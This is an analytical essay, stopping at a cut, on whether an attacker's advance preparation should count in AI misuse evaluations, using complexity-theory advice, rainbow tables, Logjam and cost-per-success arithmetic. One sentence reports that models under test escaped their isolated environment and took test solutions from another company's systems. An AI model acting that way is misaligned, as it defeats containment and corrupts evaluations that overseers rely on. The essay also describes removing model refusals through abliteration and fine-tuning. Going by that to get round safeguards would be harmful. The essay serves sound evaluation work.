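# Should an attacker's advance preparation count in evaluations of AI misuse capability?

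## Misuse evaluations and the idea of advice

A misuse capability evaluation tests how much harm a person could do with an AI model's help. Developers and government institutes run these tests on hacking, biology and chemistry, mostly before a model's release. The result depends on both the model and what the testers let their imagined attacker bring to the attempt.

Suppose a developer gives a new model a security exercise in which it must break into a small practice server within an hour, and the model fails. An attacker then downloads the same model and spends a week collecting similar exercises, training the model further on the ones it solved, and rewriting the program that passes the model's commands to the computer. The prepared copy breaks into the practice server within an hour, with no earlier exposure to it. Both results are accurate, so which one should the evaluation report?

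Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely downloadable coding model, on 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. With the ordinary setup, the model solved an average of 58% of them on a single attempt. Eight GPU-hours of extra computing, costing less than $36, raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. The largest gain came from letting the model rewrite its own prompt after each failed attempt, which happens during the attack, so the improvement mostly doesn't reflect the value of preparation. Training the model and redesigning its program beforehand also helped, but used more of the computing budget.

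Wei and colleagues separate computing done before an attack from computing done during it. This distinction has lasted better than the model, which is now old. Preparation is all the work done before the attempt begins, whoever does it or pays for it. Online effort is the time, computation and number of attempts used in the attack itself.

### What the tests decide, and how they work

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a company usually writes down capability thresholds in advance, runs tests, and has experts judge from all the results together whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards or restricts the release. Only some thresholds specify an attacker. Amazon's concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while Microsoft's top level covers both a novice and a well-resourced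 expert. None of the thresholds in the Forum's comparison of its members gives a figure for how long the attacker has prepared.

That gap matters because the tests are supposed to isolate what the model adds. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's skill, money and equipment to a partly built ladder, and describes evaluators as looking for the missing rungs that a model supplies. Evaluators use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already manage without it. Attackers also add rungs when they prepare, sometimes with the model's help and sometimes without it.

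Developers have based release decisions on such findings. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, because the model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on its own. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, reports that the company first let vetted security partners test that model, then offered it as a service, and finally published the model itself.

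A model's first answer understates its capability, so testers use elicitation, the technical work of bringing out the model's full capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: improving prompts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and choosing the best, having several copies of the model criticise each other, and building a scaffold, a program that breaks the work into steps and feeds results back to the model. These techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training computation. The Institute also observes that malicious actors differ in how much of this work they could do themselves.

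So elicitation is partly preparation that the evaluator does in place of the attacker. If a team spends a month building a scaffold for hacking exercises and then reports a score, that score measures the capability of a prepared attacker, even if the team does not say so. The Frontier Model Forum complains that elicitation is not standardised, which makes results from different developers hard to compare.

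Many of the scores come from capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human security competitions have used for years. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four competitions. Each has a written description, some starter files, and a secret string, the flag, that the agent (a model acting through a scaffold) can reach only by exploiting a weakness. In one exercise, the agent gets a copy of the code behind a login page. The code contains a username and password, as well as a bug in the check for one-time passwords. The copy has only a dummy flag, so the agent has to get into a separate server running the same code to obtain the real one. The agent types a command, reads the output, adds it to its memory and types another, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A program then compares the answer with the flag and gives a score of one or zero.

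The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest exercise in *Cybench* and almost 25 hours for the hardest. The format has known weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. The agent is told that a flag exists and what to look for, and some solutions are public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

Because models answer with some randomness, testers run each exercise several times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that Wei and colleagues also use. If a tester records $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, then

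$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ recorded all fail. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts, the formula gives 3/12, or 0.25, for $k = 1$. For $k = 4$, there are 495 ways to draw four attempts and 126 ways to draw four failures, so pass@4 is $1 - 126/495$, or about 0.75. An attacker with four tries would therefore succeed about three times in four, even though a single try usually fails. The simpler calculation, $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$, gives 0.68, but Chen and colleagues warn against it because it is biased low.

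Extra tries help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success and withstand the failures. Finding the flag confirms a success, but a failure can still prevent further tries. A real login page, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt against targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker in that position has to make any improvements beforehand, as they point out, so preparation matters most when online effort is limited.

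### Why downloadable weights change the question

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers send it text through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is a file of weights, the numbers set by training, which anyone may download and run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who download a model can switch off any filter outside it and retrain it however they like, with nobody watching, and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

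A customer of a hosted model can also prepare, for example by refining prompts or writing a scaffold. But the company may notice this preparation. It can close the account, tighten a filter or replace the model, and a tuned prompt may then stop working. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists all of these measures among the controls that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. A downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner changes it, so earlier preparation remains useful.

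Some changes to a model take little work. For example, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers used a technique known as abliteration to make an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which had weaker refusals but could still do most of its normal tasks. Removing refusals adds no skill, but it lets an attacker use the skill the model already has, and it only has to be done once. Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people who could never have done it themselves.

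Tse and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and a hosted model as its provider runs it. This rule is sensible, but the two cases aren't fully separate. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues concede that customers can override safeguards that way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would mean preparing on one model and attacking through another.

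Even a test with a deliberately weak attacker can include advance preparation. In *FUSE* (2026), a suite of misuse tests, the attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise or laboratory, and can only send queries to a commercial service. However, the prompts draw on material that experts selected and on an automated sequence of escalating requests, so the novice starts with work that experts have already done.

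### Advice in complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, has an exact notion of this kind of help. *Some Connections between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes* (Karp and Lipton, 1980) introduced it in the form of machines that take advice.

The problems are yes-or-no questions about strings of bits, for example whether the number that a string encodes is prime. Theorists call the set of strings with the answer "yes" a language, $L$. An ordinary algorithm is uniform: one fixed program handles strings of every length. A machine with advice receives a second string, $\alpha_n$, next to its input $x$. That string may depend on $n$, the length of the input, and on nothing else about it. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a draft textbook, require that

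$$M(x, \alpha_n) = 1 \iff x \in L \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ of length } n$$

If the machine's running time and the length of its advice both grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the language belongs to the class P/poly. ("P" stands for polynomial time, and "poly" for the polynomial length of the advice.)

Primality testing is a simple example. A standard fast test checks a number against randomly chosen bases, and an unlucky choice can let a composite number pass as prime. For numbers that fit in 32 bits, using the bases 2, 7 and 61 always gives the right answer, and the test is still fast. Someone had to find those three bases, but now anyone can use them.

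Advice can also let a machine decide languages that no program can decide alone. If we number all computer programs, we can define a unary language, one whose strings consist entirely of ones, that contains the string of $n$ ones exactly when program number $n$ eventually halts. No algorithm can decide this language, since one that did would solve Alan Turing's halting problem. But there is only one candidate string at each length, so a single bit of advice can give the answer, and the machine only has to output it. The definition of advice requires that the right bit exist, not that anyone could find it. To address this, an evaluator would have to add a requirement of constructivity, which limits the resources used to find the advice.

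Advice seems like cheating, but the limit on its length restricts what it can do. A table of answers for all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$ would decide any language, but it would need $2^n$ bits, far more than P/poly allows. Karp and Lipton also gave a reason to think that short advice leaves hard problems hard. If it made every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check) easy, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of apparently harder problem classes, would collapse to its second level, which most theorists do not expect.

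Cryptographers still assume that attackers have advice despite the halting example, and *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, from a cryptography course at MIT, gives the practical reason. Advice models precomputation, where an attacker does a large amount of work once and then solves many instances with little extra work. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for one small circuit able to solve a hard logic problem with up to 100,000 variables, then has it made into a chip. The search might take years, but whoever held the chip afterwards could threaten every encryption scheme whose key was not huge.

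Under the strict definition, advice cannot depend on the input $x$ itself. This excludes a hint about one particular target, which would count as advice in everyday speech. The restriction is essential because if advice could depend on $x$, one bit would be enough to decide any language, making the concept trivial.

### Capability with and without advice

AI evaluators speak of elicitation, adaptation-time compute or the threat model rather than advice. The definitions below adapt the complexity theorists' idea for analysis, and the fit is loose in places.

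Fix a class of tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises of a certain kind, and draw one at random. Let $S(M, b, a)$ be the probability that model $M$ solves it with online budget $b$ and advice $a$. The budget covers time, computation and attempts, so the $k$ in pass@k is part of $b$. Advice is whatever artefact the preparation leaves behind and the attacker brings along. Uniform capability is success with a general-purpose setup and nothing prepared for the task:

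$$U(M, b) = S(M, b, \varnothing)$$

Advice-assisted capability is the best that the same model achieves on the same online budget, given advice that costs at most $c$ to produce and has size at most $s$:

$$A(M, b \mid c, s) = \max_{\substack{\text{cost}(a) \le c \\ \text{size}(a) \le s}} S(M, b, a)$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the attacker may always bring nothing. It never falls as $c$ and $s$ increase. Nobody can measure it exactly. An evaluator who tries ten kinds of preparation learns only that $A$ is at least as high as the best result among them, and an eleventh kind might do better.

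In the definition of $A$, the attacker chooses the advice before the task is set, which corresponds to the rule that advice may not depend on the input. This order greatly affects the success rate. Suppose half the tasks concern websites and half concern ciphers, and the model solves 20% of each unaided. A website manual raises success on website tasks to 80% and leaves cipher tasks at 20%, while a cipher manual does the reverse. An attacker with room for one manual solves 50% of tasks on average if they must choose it before seeing the task, and 80% if they can choose it afterwards. If they can see the task first and bring anything at all, the best choice is the flag, which is a few dozen characters long and gives a success rate of 100%.

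Task-specific advice helps with a whole class of tasks, as the manuals do. Instance-specific advice concerns one target or test item, as the flag does. Real cases can be hard to classify. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, for $20.40. In the test, this information was a hint about a single target, but it would help an attacker against every computer that still runs the unpatched browser.

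The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, P/poly limits the size of the advice but ignores the work needed to produce it, which real attackers have to do. Second, a full table of answers is too long to serve as advice in P/poly because it must cover $2^n$ inputs, but an AI test has far fewer items. The flags for all 40 exercises in *Cybench* would fit on a page. A size limit alone therefore cannot stop the advice from containing the answers. The evaluator also has to keep the test items away from whoever prepares the advice, as Wei and colleagues did when they set aside 54 exercises for development and tested on the other 36.

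Advice comes in several forms, and an attacker can combine them.

- Stored answers are the flags, keys or finished solutions themselves. They can reach a model without anyone's intending it, through training data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained test solutions. Those models acquired their answer sheet online.
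- Reference collections are manuals, papers, code and records of past attacks that the model can search as it works. They can undo a safeguard. Some developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, but Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use such material when somebody supplies it.
- Prompts and agent programs tell the model how to go about a kind of task, which tools to use and when to change course. Wei and colleagues had the model redesign its own workflow, keeping the versions that did best on the development exercises.
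- Fine-tuned weights store preparation in the model itself. In the notation above, $M$ stays the released model and the change to its weights counts as part of $a$. The change need not take much data: Wei and colleagues trained on only 33 of the model's own successful runs and saw improvement on exercises outside the training set. When evaluators train a model further to estimate what an attacker could make of it, the practice goes by the name of malicious fine-tuning.
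- The model's own notes record what it tried and where it failed. The basic agent in Wei and colleagues' study wipes its memory before each new attempt, so every try starts from nothing. Their prompt-rewriting variant carries lessons forward from one attempt to the next. Within a single attack that is online effort; notes that the attacker saves and brings to a later target have become advice.

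## Preparation that can be reused against many targets

Notes saved from one target help an attacker only if there are other targets like it. Cryptographers have studied this kind of reuse since at least 1980. In several cases people did the preparation and reported figures for how much work it took and how much less work each attack then required.

### Hellman's trade-off

A cipher scrambles a message under a secret key. Suppose there are $N$ possible keys, and the attacker knows one message that every target encrypts, such as a run of eight blanks. The attacker could wait for a target's scrambled blanks and try all $N$ keys on them, which needs almost no storage. Or the attacker could scramble the blanks under every key beforehand and store the results in a table of $N$ entries, so that each target takes a single look-up. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, described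 a method that needs less storage than the full table and less work per target than trying every key.

The method links keys into chains. The attacker picks a key at random, scrambles the fixed message under it and trims the result to the length of a key. That gives a second key, which leads to a third in the same way. The attacker builds many such chains and stores only the first and last key of each. Later, when a target's scrambled message arrives, the attacker trims it and continues the chain from there, checking at each step whether the current key is one of the stored ends. If it is, the attacker rebuilds that chain from its first key to find the target's key. Some matches are false alarms, where a different chain reaches the same end. Hellman showed that these add at most 50% to the expected work.

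Chains also merge when two different keys lead to the same next key. The chains are identical from then on, so the rest of the second one is wasted. The larger the table, the more often a new chain runs into an old one. Hellman calculated that for a table of $m$ chains of $t$ keys each, there is little to gain from going beyond $mt^2 = N$, where about 80% of the keys in the table are still distinct. The attacker can instead build many tables of that size, each with its own way of trimming. Chains in different tables can still cross, but they separate again at the next step.

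For a key space of $2^{30}$, or just over a billion keys, the attacker can set both $m$ and $t$ to $2^{10}$, which is 1,024. One table then covers at most $2^{20}$ keys, so the attacker needs about 1,024 tables:

$$\underbrace{2^{10}}_{\text{tables}} \times \underbrace{2^{10}}_{\text{chains per table}} \times \underbrace{2^{10}}_{\text{keys per chain}} = 2^{30} \text{ steps, once}$$

The attacker stores $2^{10}$ pairs of keys in each of $2^{10}$ tables, or $2^{20}$ entries. Finding a key takes up to $2^{10}$ steps in each table, or about $2^{20}$ steps. In general, the method takes $N$ steps of preparation, stores $N^{2/3}$ entries, and then takes $N^{2/3}$ steps to find each key.

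On a computer that does a million steps a second, the preparation would take 18 minutes and each key after that about one second. Trying keys one by one would take nine minutes per key on average. Because of overlaps, one set of 1,024 tables finds a random key only about 55% of the time, and a second set raises that to about 80%. An attacker who wants a single key gains nothing, since the preparation takes as long as trying every key.

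Hellman also priced a machine for attacking DES, then the US standard cipher, which has $2^{56}$ keys. It would cost about $4 million, spend roughly a year preparing its tables and then find 100 keys a day. Hellman put the cost at around $10 per key, compared with $5,000 for a machine that searched from scratch each time. The $10 figure depends on having 100 keys to find every day. Hellman estimated that wear on the parts alone would cost about $2,500 a day, so an attacker with one key to find each day would pay at least that much for it.

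### Rainbow tables

In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (2003), Oechslin showed how to avoid most merges. Hellman trimmed results the same way throughout a table, but Oechslin trimmed them differently at each step along the chain, which gave these "rainbow tables" their name. If two chains reach the same key at different positions, the next result is trimmed differently in each, so the chains separate again. They merge only if they collide at the same position, which for chains of length $t$ happens in one collision out of $t$. One large table can therefore replace $t$ of Hellman's small ones, and searching it takes about half as many calculations.

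Oechslin tried this on Windows passwords. An operating system normally stores a hash of a password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and hard to reverse. An old Windows format split each password into two halves of seven characters and turned lower-case letters into capitals, so there were only about $2^{37}$ possible halves made of letters and digits. With 1.4 gigabytes of tables, which fitted on two CD-ROMs, an ordinary computer recovered all 500 test passwords, taking an average of 13.6 seconds each. The best earlier kind of table took 101 seconds. Part of that gain came from halving the calculations, and the rest came from rainbow chains all having the same length, which made false alarms rarer and quicker to rule out.

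The preparation took about ten times the work of hashing every possible password half once, or about 23 days at the 700,000 hashes a second that Oechslin's computer managed. Oechslin expected these tables to find 99.9% of passwords, and estimated that a 90% success rate would have needed only three times the work of hashing every half once. Most of the preparation therefore went into raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9%. An evaluator who reports one figure for a "prepared" attacker hides this kind of choice between less preparation and a higher success rate.

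### One week of computing, thousands of websites

Both kinds of table work because many targets do the same calculation. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), an updated account of their 2015 Logjam study, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues measured how many real targets an attacker could reach this way.

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen. The computers share a public prime number $p$ and a public base $g$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the other picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$, and both can then compute the key, $g^{ab} \bmod p$. An eavesdropper could also compute the key after recovering $a$ from $g^a \bmod p$, which is called computing a discrete logarithm. The best known method for primes of the size used in these exchanges has four stages. The first three take by far the longest and depend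 only on $p$, so an attacker can complete them before choosing a target.

Adrian and colleagues did this advance work for two 512-bit primes, a size left over from US export restrictions of the 1990s. Each prime took a week and about 89,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). After that, breaking a connection that used either prime took a median of 70 seconds on one server. They deliberately did more of the advance work than necessary to shorten the last stage, which an attacker has to finish while the victim's software is still waiting for the connection. Web browsers do not wait long unless the attacker uses a trick to hold the connection open.

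In March 2015, 8.4% of the popular websites that offered encryption still accepted 512-bit keys. Of those sites, 82% used one of the two primes, which came with the Apache web server software, and another 10% used the other, which was the default of an Apache add-on. The remaining 8% used 463 different primes. Two weeks of preparation therefore covered 92% of the vulnerable sites, and preparing for the rest would have taken nearly nine more years on the same equipment. Browsers no longer chose such short keys by themselves, but Adrian and colleagues found a flaw, which they named Logjam, that let an attacker positioned between browser and server force the connection to use one.

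They also estimated the cost for 1024-bit primes, which most servers used at the time. Preparation for one prime would take about six million core-years, or a year on special-purpose hardware costing roughly $13 million, and each connection would then take about 30 core-days. These estimates could be off by a factor of ten. Preparing for one prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular websites, and preparing for ten would have raised that share only to 24%. Preparing for a different prime would have exposed 66% of servers for virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use for remote access. Adrian and colleagues argue that leaked documents are consistent with the US National Security Agency having done this kind of preparation, though they accept that the agency may have had another method.

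### When somebody else has already paid

In January 2026, Google's security company Mandiant published rainbow tables for Net-NTLMv1, an old Windows login protocol. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, reports that anyone with the tables can recover a key in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. Before that, recovering a key often meant buying expensive equipment or sending sensitive data to an outside service.

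Mandiant published the tables for defensive reasons. Researchers had known since 1999 that the protocol was weak, but Mandiant's consultants kept finding it in use, and the company wanted security staff to be able to prove the danger to their employers. Whether publishing was worth the risk depends on how many organisations switch the protocol off as a result, and Losby gives no figures for that. But attackers could now download the tables instead of making their own. Other people in the password-cracking community soon hosted ready-to-use versions, so Mandiant could no longer withdraw them. An evaluation would be wrong about this case if it counted the full work of preparation against every attacker, or if it assumed that attackers have only what they made themselves.

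### How defenders make stored work useless

Oechslin's tables depended on what he called poor design: Windows scrambled the same fixed text in the same way for every password. The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the system creates for each password, stores next to the hash and mixes into the calculation. The same password then gives different hashes with different salts, so a table made for one salt doesn't work for another. In the example with $2^{30}$ keys, a 32-bit salt would raise the preparation needed to cover every salt to $2^{62}$ steps. Openwall, a project that develops password-security software, describes rainbow tables as infeasible against large random salts. Hellman proposed much the same defence in 1980, using a random value sent at the start of each message.

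Salting stops an attacker from reusing the same work against many victims, but it does not protect a weak password from an attacker who wants only that one. The salt is stored next to the hash, so an attacker who steals both can still try all $2^{30}$ possibilities. In terms of advice, salting leaves only instance-specific preparation, which the attacker must redo for each target and cannot begin before seeing the salt.

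Attackers can also share work across targets without stored tables or any other advance preparation. Openwall points out that with a very large number of unsalted hashes, it may be quicker to hash each candidate password once and compare the result with all of them.

Fresh parameters protect key exchange in the same way that salts protect passwords. If every server had generated its own 512-bit prime, a week of computing would have broken only one server. But an attacker could still spend a week on an important target, so Adrian and colleagues recommend primes of at least 2048 bits or a different kind of key exchange. They see no apparent disadvantage in sharing a prime that is strong enough.

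Patching instead removes the weakness that the preparation relied on, but only where somebody installs the patch or stops using the weak system. Net-NTLMv1 was still in use more than two decades after its weakness became public. Losby recommends disabling the protocol and watching for attackers who switch it back on.

### A method that a model found

An AI model can also do the preparation, and the result can be a method that works without the model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports such a case from July 2026, in which Claude Mythos Preview looked for weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had come through two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates in the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that would withstand quantum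 computers.

Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work. The model could also draw on other people's preparation. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already proved that an attacker who obtained a certain kind of symmetry in the scheme's mathematical structure could halve its security. The model found a symmetry that an attacker can compute from the public key.

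*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes a general method for recovering HAWK keys and includes a working program for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a practice target. The method reduces the expected work for that version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering one key takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, or some 355 core-hours. The program runs without an AI model. The versions meant for real use remain out of reach, though the estimated work for HAWK-512 fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$.

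A test might give a model one HAWK-256 public key and an afternoon. The model would have to make a discovery that took 60 hours unless it was given the method, in which case it would only have to run a program. Its score would then measure almost none of its skill in cryptography, but would correctly show what an attacker with the program could do.

An attacker could reuse this method against any HAWK-256 key, but nobody was ever at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. The designers said that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the size of the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

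The $100,000 is also a low estimate of what such preparation costs in general. It covers a search that succeeded, but an attacker who doesn't know which scheme is weak will also pay for searches that find nothing. Someone also has to check the result. This was easy for HAWK, because a recovered key can be tested by signing a message with it. But in the same project the model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the improvement was correct.

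### Cost per success

The same arithmetic applies to all these cases, though they differ in scale. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes measuring an attack by its expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. On one exercise, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs and each run cost $3.81, so a success cost only about $224 despite the low success rate. The UK AI Security Institute has adopted the measure and suggests calculating it at several budget limits, since a poorly chosen limit can make success look more expensive than it is.

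Irregular's measure covers the cost of the runs. To include preparation, let $P$ be its cost, $n$ the number of targets, $c$ the online cost of one attempt and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose first that the attacker can keep trying each target until an attempt works. If attempts are independent, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average and costs $c/p$. Breaking all $n$ targets therefore costs $P + nc/p$, and dividing by the $n$ successes gives

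$$\frac{c}{p} + \frac{P}{n}$$

Now suppose that each target allows only one attempt, because a failure locks the account or alerts the defender. The attacker spends $P + nc$ and can expect $np$ successes, so the cost per success is

$$\frac{c}{p} + \frac{P}{np}$$

The first term is the same in both formulas, but the second formula divides the preparation among only the targets that the attacker actually breaks.

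Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let an attempt cost $50 and let preparation raise the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.2. Preparation costs $100,000, the same as the HAWK search, but nothing else here comes from a real attack. Without preparation, a success costs $50/0.02, or $2,500, however many targets there are. With preparation, the online part falls to $250, and the rest depends on $n$:

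| Targets | Cost per success, repeated attempts | Cost per success, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,250 | $500,250 |
| 10 | $10,250 | $50,250 |
| 45 | $2,472 | $11,361 |
| 223 | $698 | $2,492 |
| 1,000 | $350 | $750 |
| 10,000 | $260 | $300 |

Preparation is worthwhile for an attacker with at least 45 targets if attempts can be repeated, or at least 223 if each target allows only one attempt. The second threshold is about five times the first because one prepared attempt in five succeeds. If the attacker downloads preparation that others have already done, such as Mandiant's tables, $P$ is close to zero and preparation is worthwhile even for a single target.

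With enough targets, $P/n$ becomes small, but it can be safely ignored only if those targets exist and the attacker has the resources for $P$ in the first place. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) criticise standard security measures that entirely leave out the effort of finding an attack. The number of targets also depends on how long the attack keeps working. If defenders patch after a month, $n$ is the number of targets that the attacker can reach in that month.

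The formulas treat $c$ and $p$ as the same for every target, which is rarely true. *The Cost of Repetition* models how an attack's cost changes with the number of times the attacker carries it out, and allows this to differ for each step. Copying a program to a second target may cost nothing, while studying the second target's network may cost as much as studying the first. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need effort for each one. Attackers who need effort for each victim have to look for unusually valuable ones. Good preparation can reduce that effort enough to make ordinary victims worthwhile. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that cheaper attacks will bring smaller organisations into range in this way. If so, $n$ depends partly on the preparation, and an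 evaluator who counts only today's likely targets will set it too low.

Cost per success can also make preparation look less useful than it is. Take 223 targets that allow one attempt each. The unprepared attacker spends $11,150 and breaks four or five of them, while the prepared attacker spends $111,150 and breaks about 45. The cost per success is nearly the same, but the unprepared attacker has run out of targets and cannot get the other 40 successes by spending more. The measure is even more misleading for a single valuable target, where the formula gives $500,250 per success with preparation and $2,500 without it. Preparation raises the chance of breaking that target from 2% to 20%, and an attacker who gets only one attempt has no other way to improve those odds by spending money.

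## Attacks that exist but that nobody can find

The formulas above count the attacker's preparation as part of the work of an attack, but the definition of security that cryptographers most often use for exact figures leaves it out. This is like giving every attacker the best possible advice, however much work it would take to produce.

Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway published an influential version of this definition in 1994. For AES with 128-bit keys, it works like a game. The attacker sends blocks of data to a sealed device, which either encrypts them with AES under a random secret key or scrambles them with a completely random permutation. The attacker has to say which. The attack's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "AES" in the two cases, so blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a nearly perfect attack has an advantage close to 1. The insecurity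 of a system $X$ is the largest advantage that any attack $A$ achieves within a cost limit $t$:

$$\text{Insec}_X(t) = \max_{A\,:\ \text{cost}(A)\, \le\, t} \text{Adv}_X(A)$$

"Any attack" means any program that exists as a mathematical object, whether or not someone could write it.

The definition lets cryptographers divide up their work. Hundreds of protocols rely on AES, and nobody can study them all closely, so researchers try to break AES itself. After years of finding no attack much better than trying every key, they conjecture that AES's insecurity is tiny for any $t$ well below $2^{128}$. Cryptographers can then prove that particular protocols are nearly as secure as AES.

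### Why adding program length did not help

At first, only an attack's running time counted. That allowed an attack containing a full table of all $2^{128}$ AES keys, which finds any key in a single look-up, so every cipher would count as broken. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway fixed this in a later version by adding the program's length to its running time. The table's length alone then brings the total to $2^{128}$.

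Bernstein and Lange show that much smaller tables still break the definition. They attack AES-128 using Hellman's trade-off with about $2^{43}$ tables of $2^{43}$ entries each. The program is about $2^{86}$ entries long and takes about $2^{86}$ steps to find a key, so AES-128 has a security level of roughly $2^{86}$ under the definition. Building the tables takes about $2^{128}$ steps, as many as trying every key, but the definition doesn't count those steps.

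Their attack on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve standardised by NIST, needs even more preparation. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The standard fixes a base point $P$, and a user's public key is $Q = kP$, where $k$ is secret. The usual way to find $k$ is to take long walks over the curve, in which each point determines the next, until two walks meet. This takes about $2^{128}$ additions.

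To prepare, an attacker starts many walks from known multiples of $P$ and follows each one until it reaches a point whose coordinate ends in 86 zero bits. The attacker stores about $2^{86}$ of these end points, along with the multiple of $P$ that each represents. The walks pass through about $2^{170}$ points. To attack a key, the attacker starts a new walk from a mixture of $P$ and $Q$. If it lands on a point from a prepared walk, it follows the same path to a stored end point. The attacker then knows that end point both as a multiple of $P$ and as a mixture of $P$ and $Q$, and comparing the two gives $k$. In Hellman's tables, by contrast, a chain that merges into a stored one usually gives a false alarm.

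The new walk needs about $2^{86}$ steps because $2^{86} \times 2^{170} = 2^{256}$, roughly the number of points on the curve. Bernstein and Lange calculate that a single attempt succeeds at least 23% of the time, and the attacker can retry after a failure. They later confirmed the method in computer experiments.

Neither attack threatens anyone. Preparing for P-256 takes $2^{42}$ (about four trillion) times as much work as breaking one key in the usual way. Bernstein and Lange estimate that the 65 megawatts supplied to a US National Security Agency data centre could support $2^{87}$ bit operations a year. Attackers might therefore manage the online part one day, but at that rate the preparation would take more than $2^{83}$ years.

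Even short advice can be impossible to find. Another of their attacks takes two blocks of AES output, appends a fixed 24-byte string, hashes the result and outputs one bit of the hash. Presumably at least one of the $2^{192}$ possible strings gives this attack an advantage of $2^{-61}$ or more, which is small but far larger than the roughly $2^{-128}$ from guessing one key. The attack would run almost instantly, but finding the string by the best known methods would mean trying about $2^{189}$ candidates and computing $2^{128}$ hashes for each.

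Free preparation also distorts comparisons, because it helps against some systems more than others. For RSA-3072, it reduces the work only from $2^{128}$ to about $2^{125}$. Bernstein and Lange also compare elliptic curves over two fields, with $2^{210}$ and $2^{211}$ elements. The smaller field has a known weakness, an explicit attack that takes $2^{91}$ steps instead of the expected $2^{104}$. Under the standard definition, curves over the smaller field have a security level of only $2^{70}$, because of a prepared attack that would take $2^{140}$ steps to find. Curves over the larger field score barely higher, so the comparison doesn't reflect the weakness that someone could actually use.

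### When many targets do not make preparation cheap

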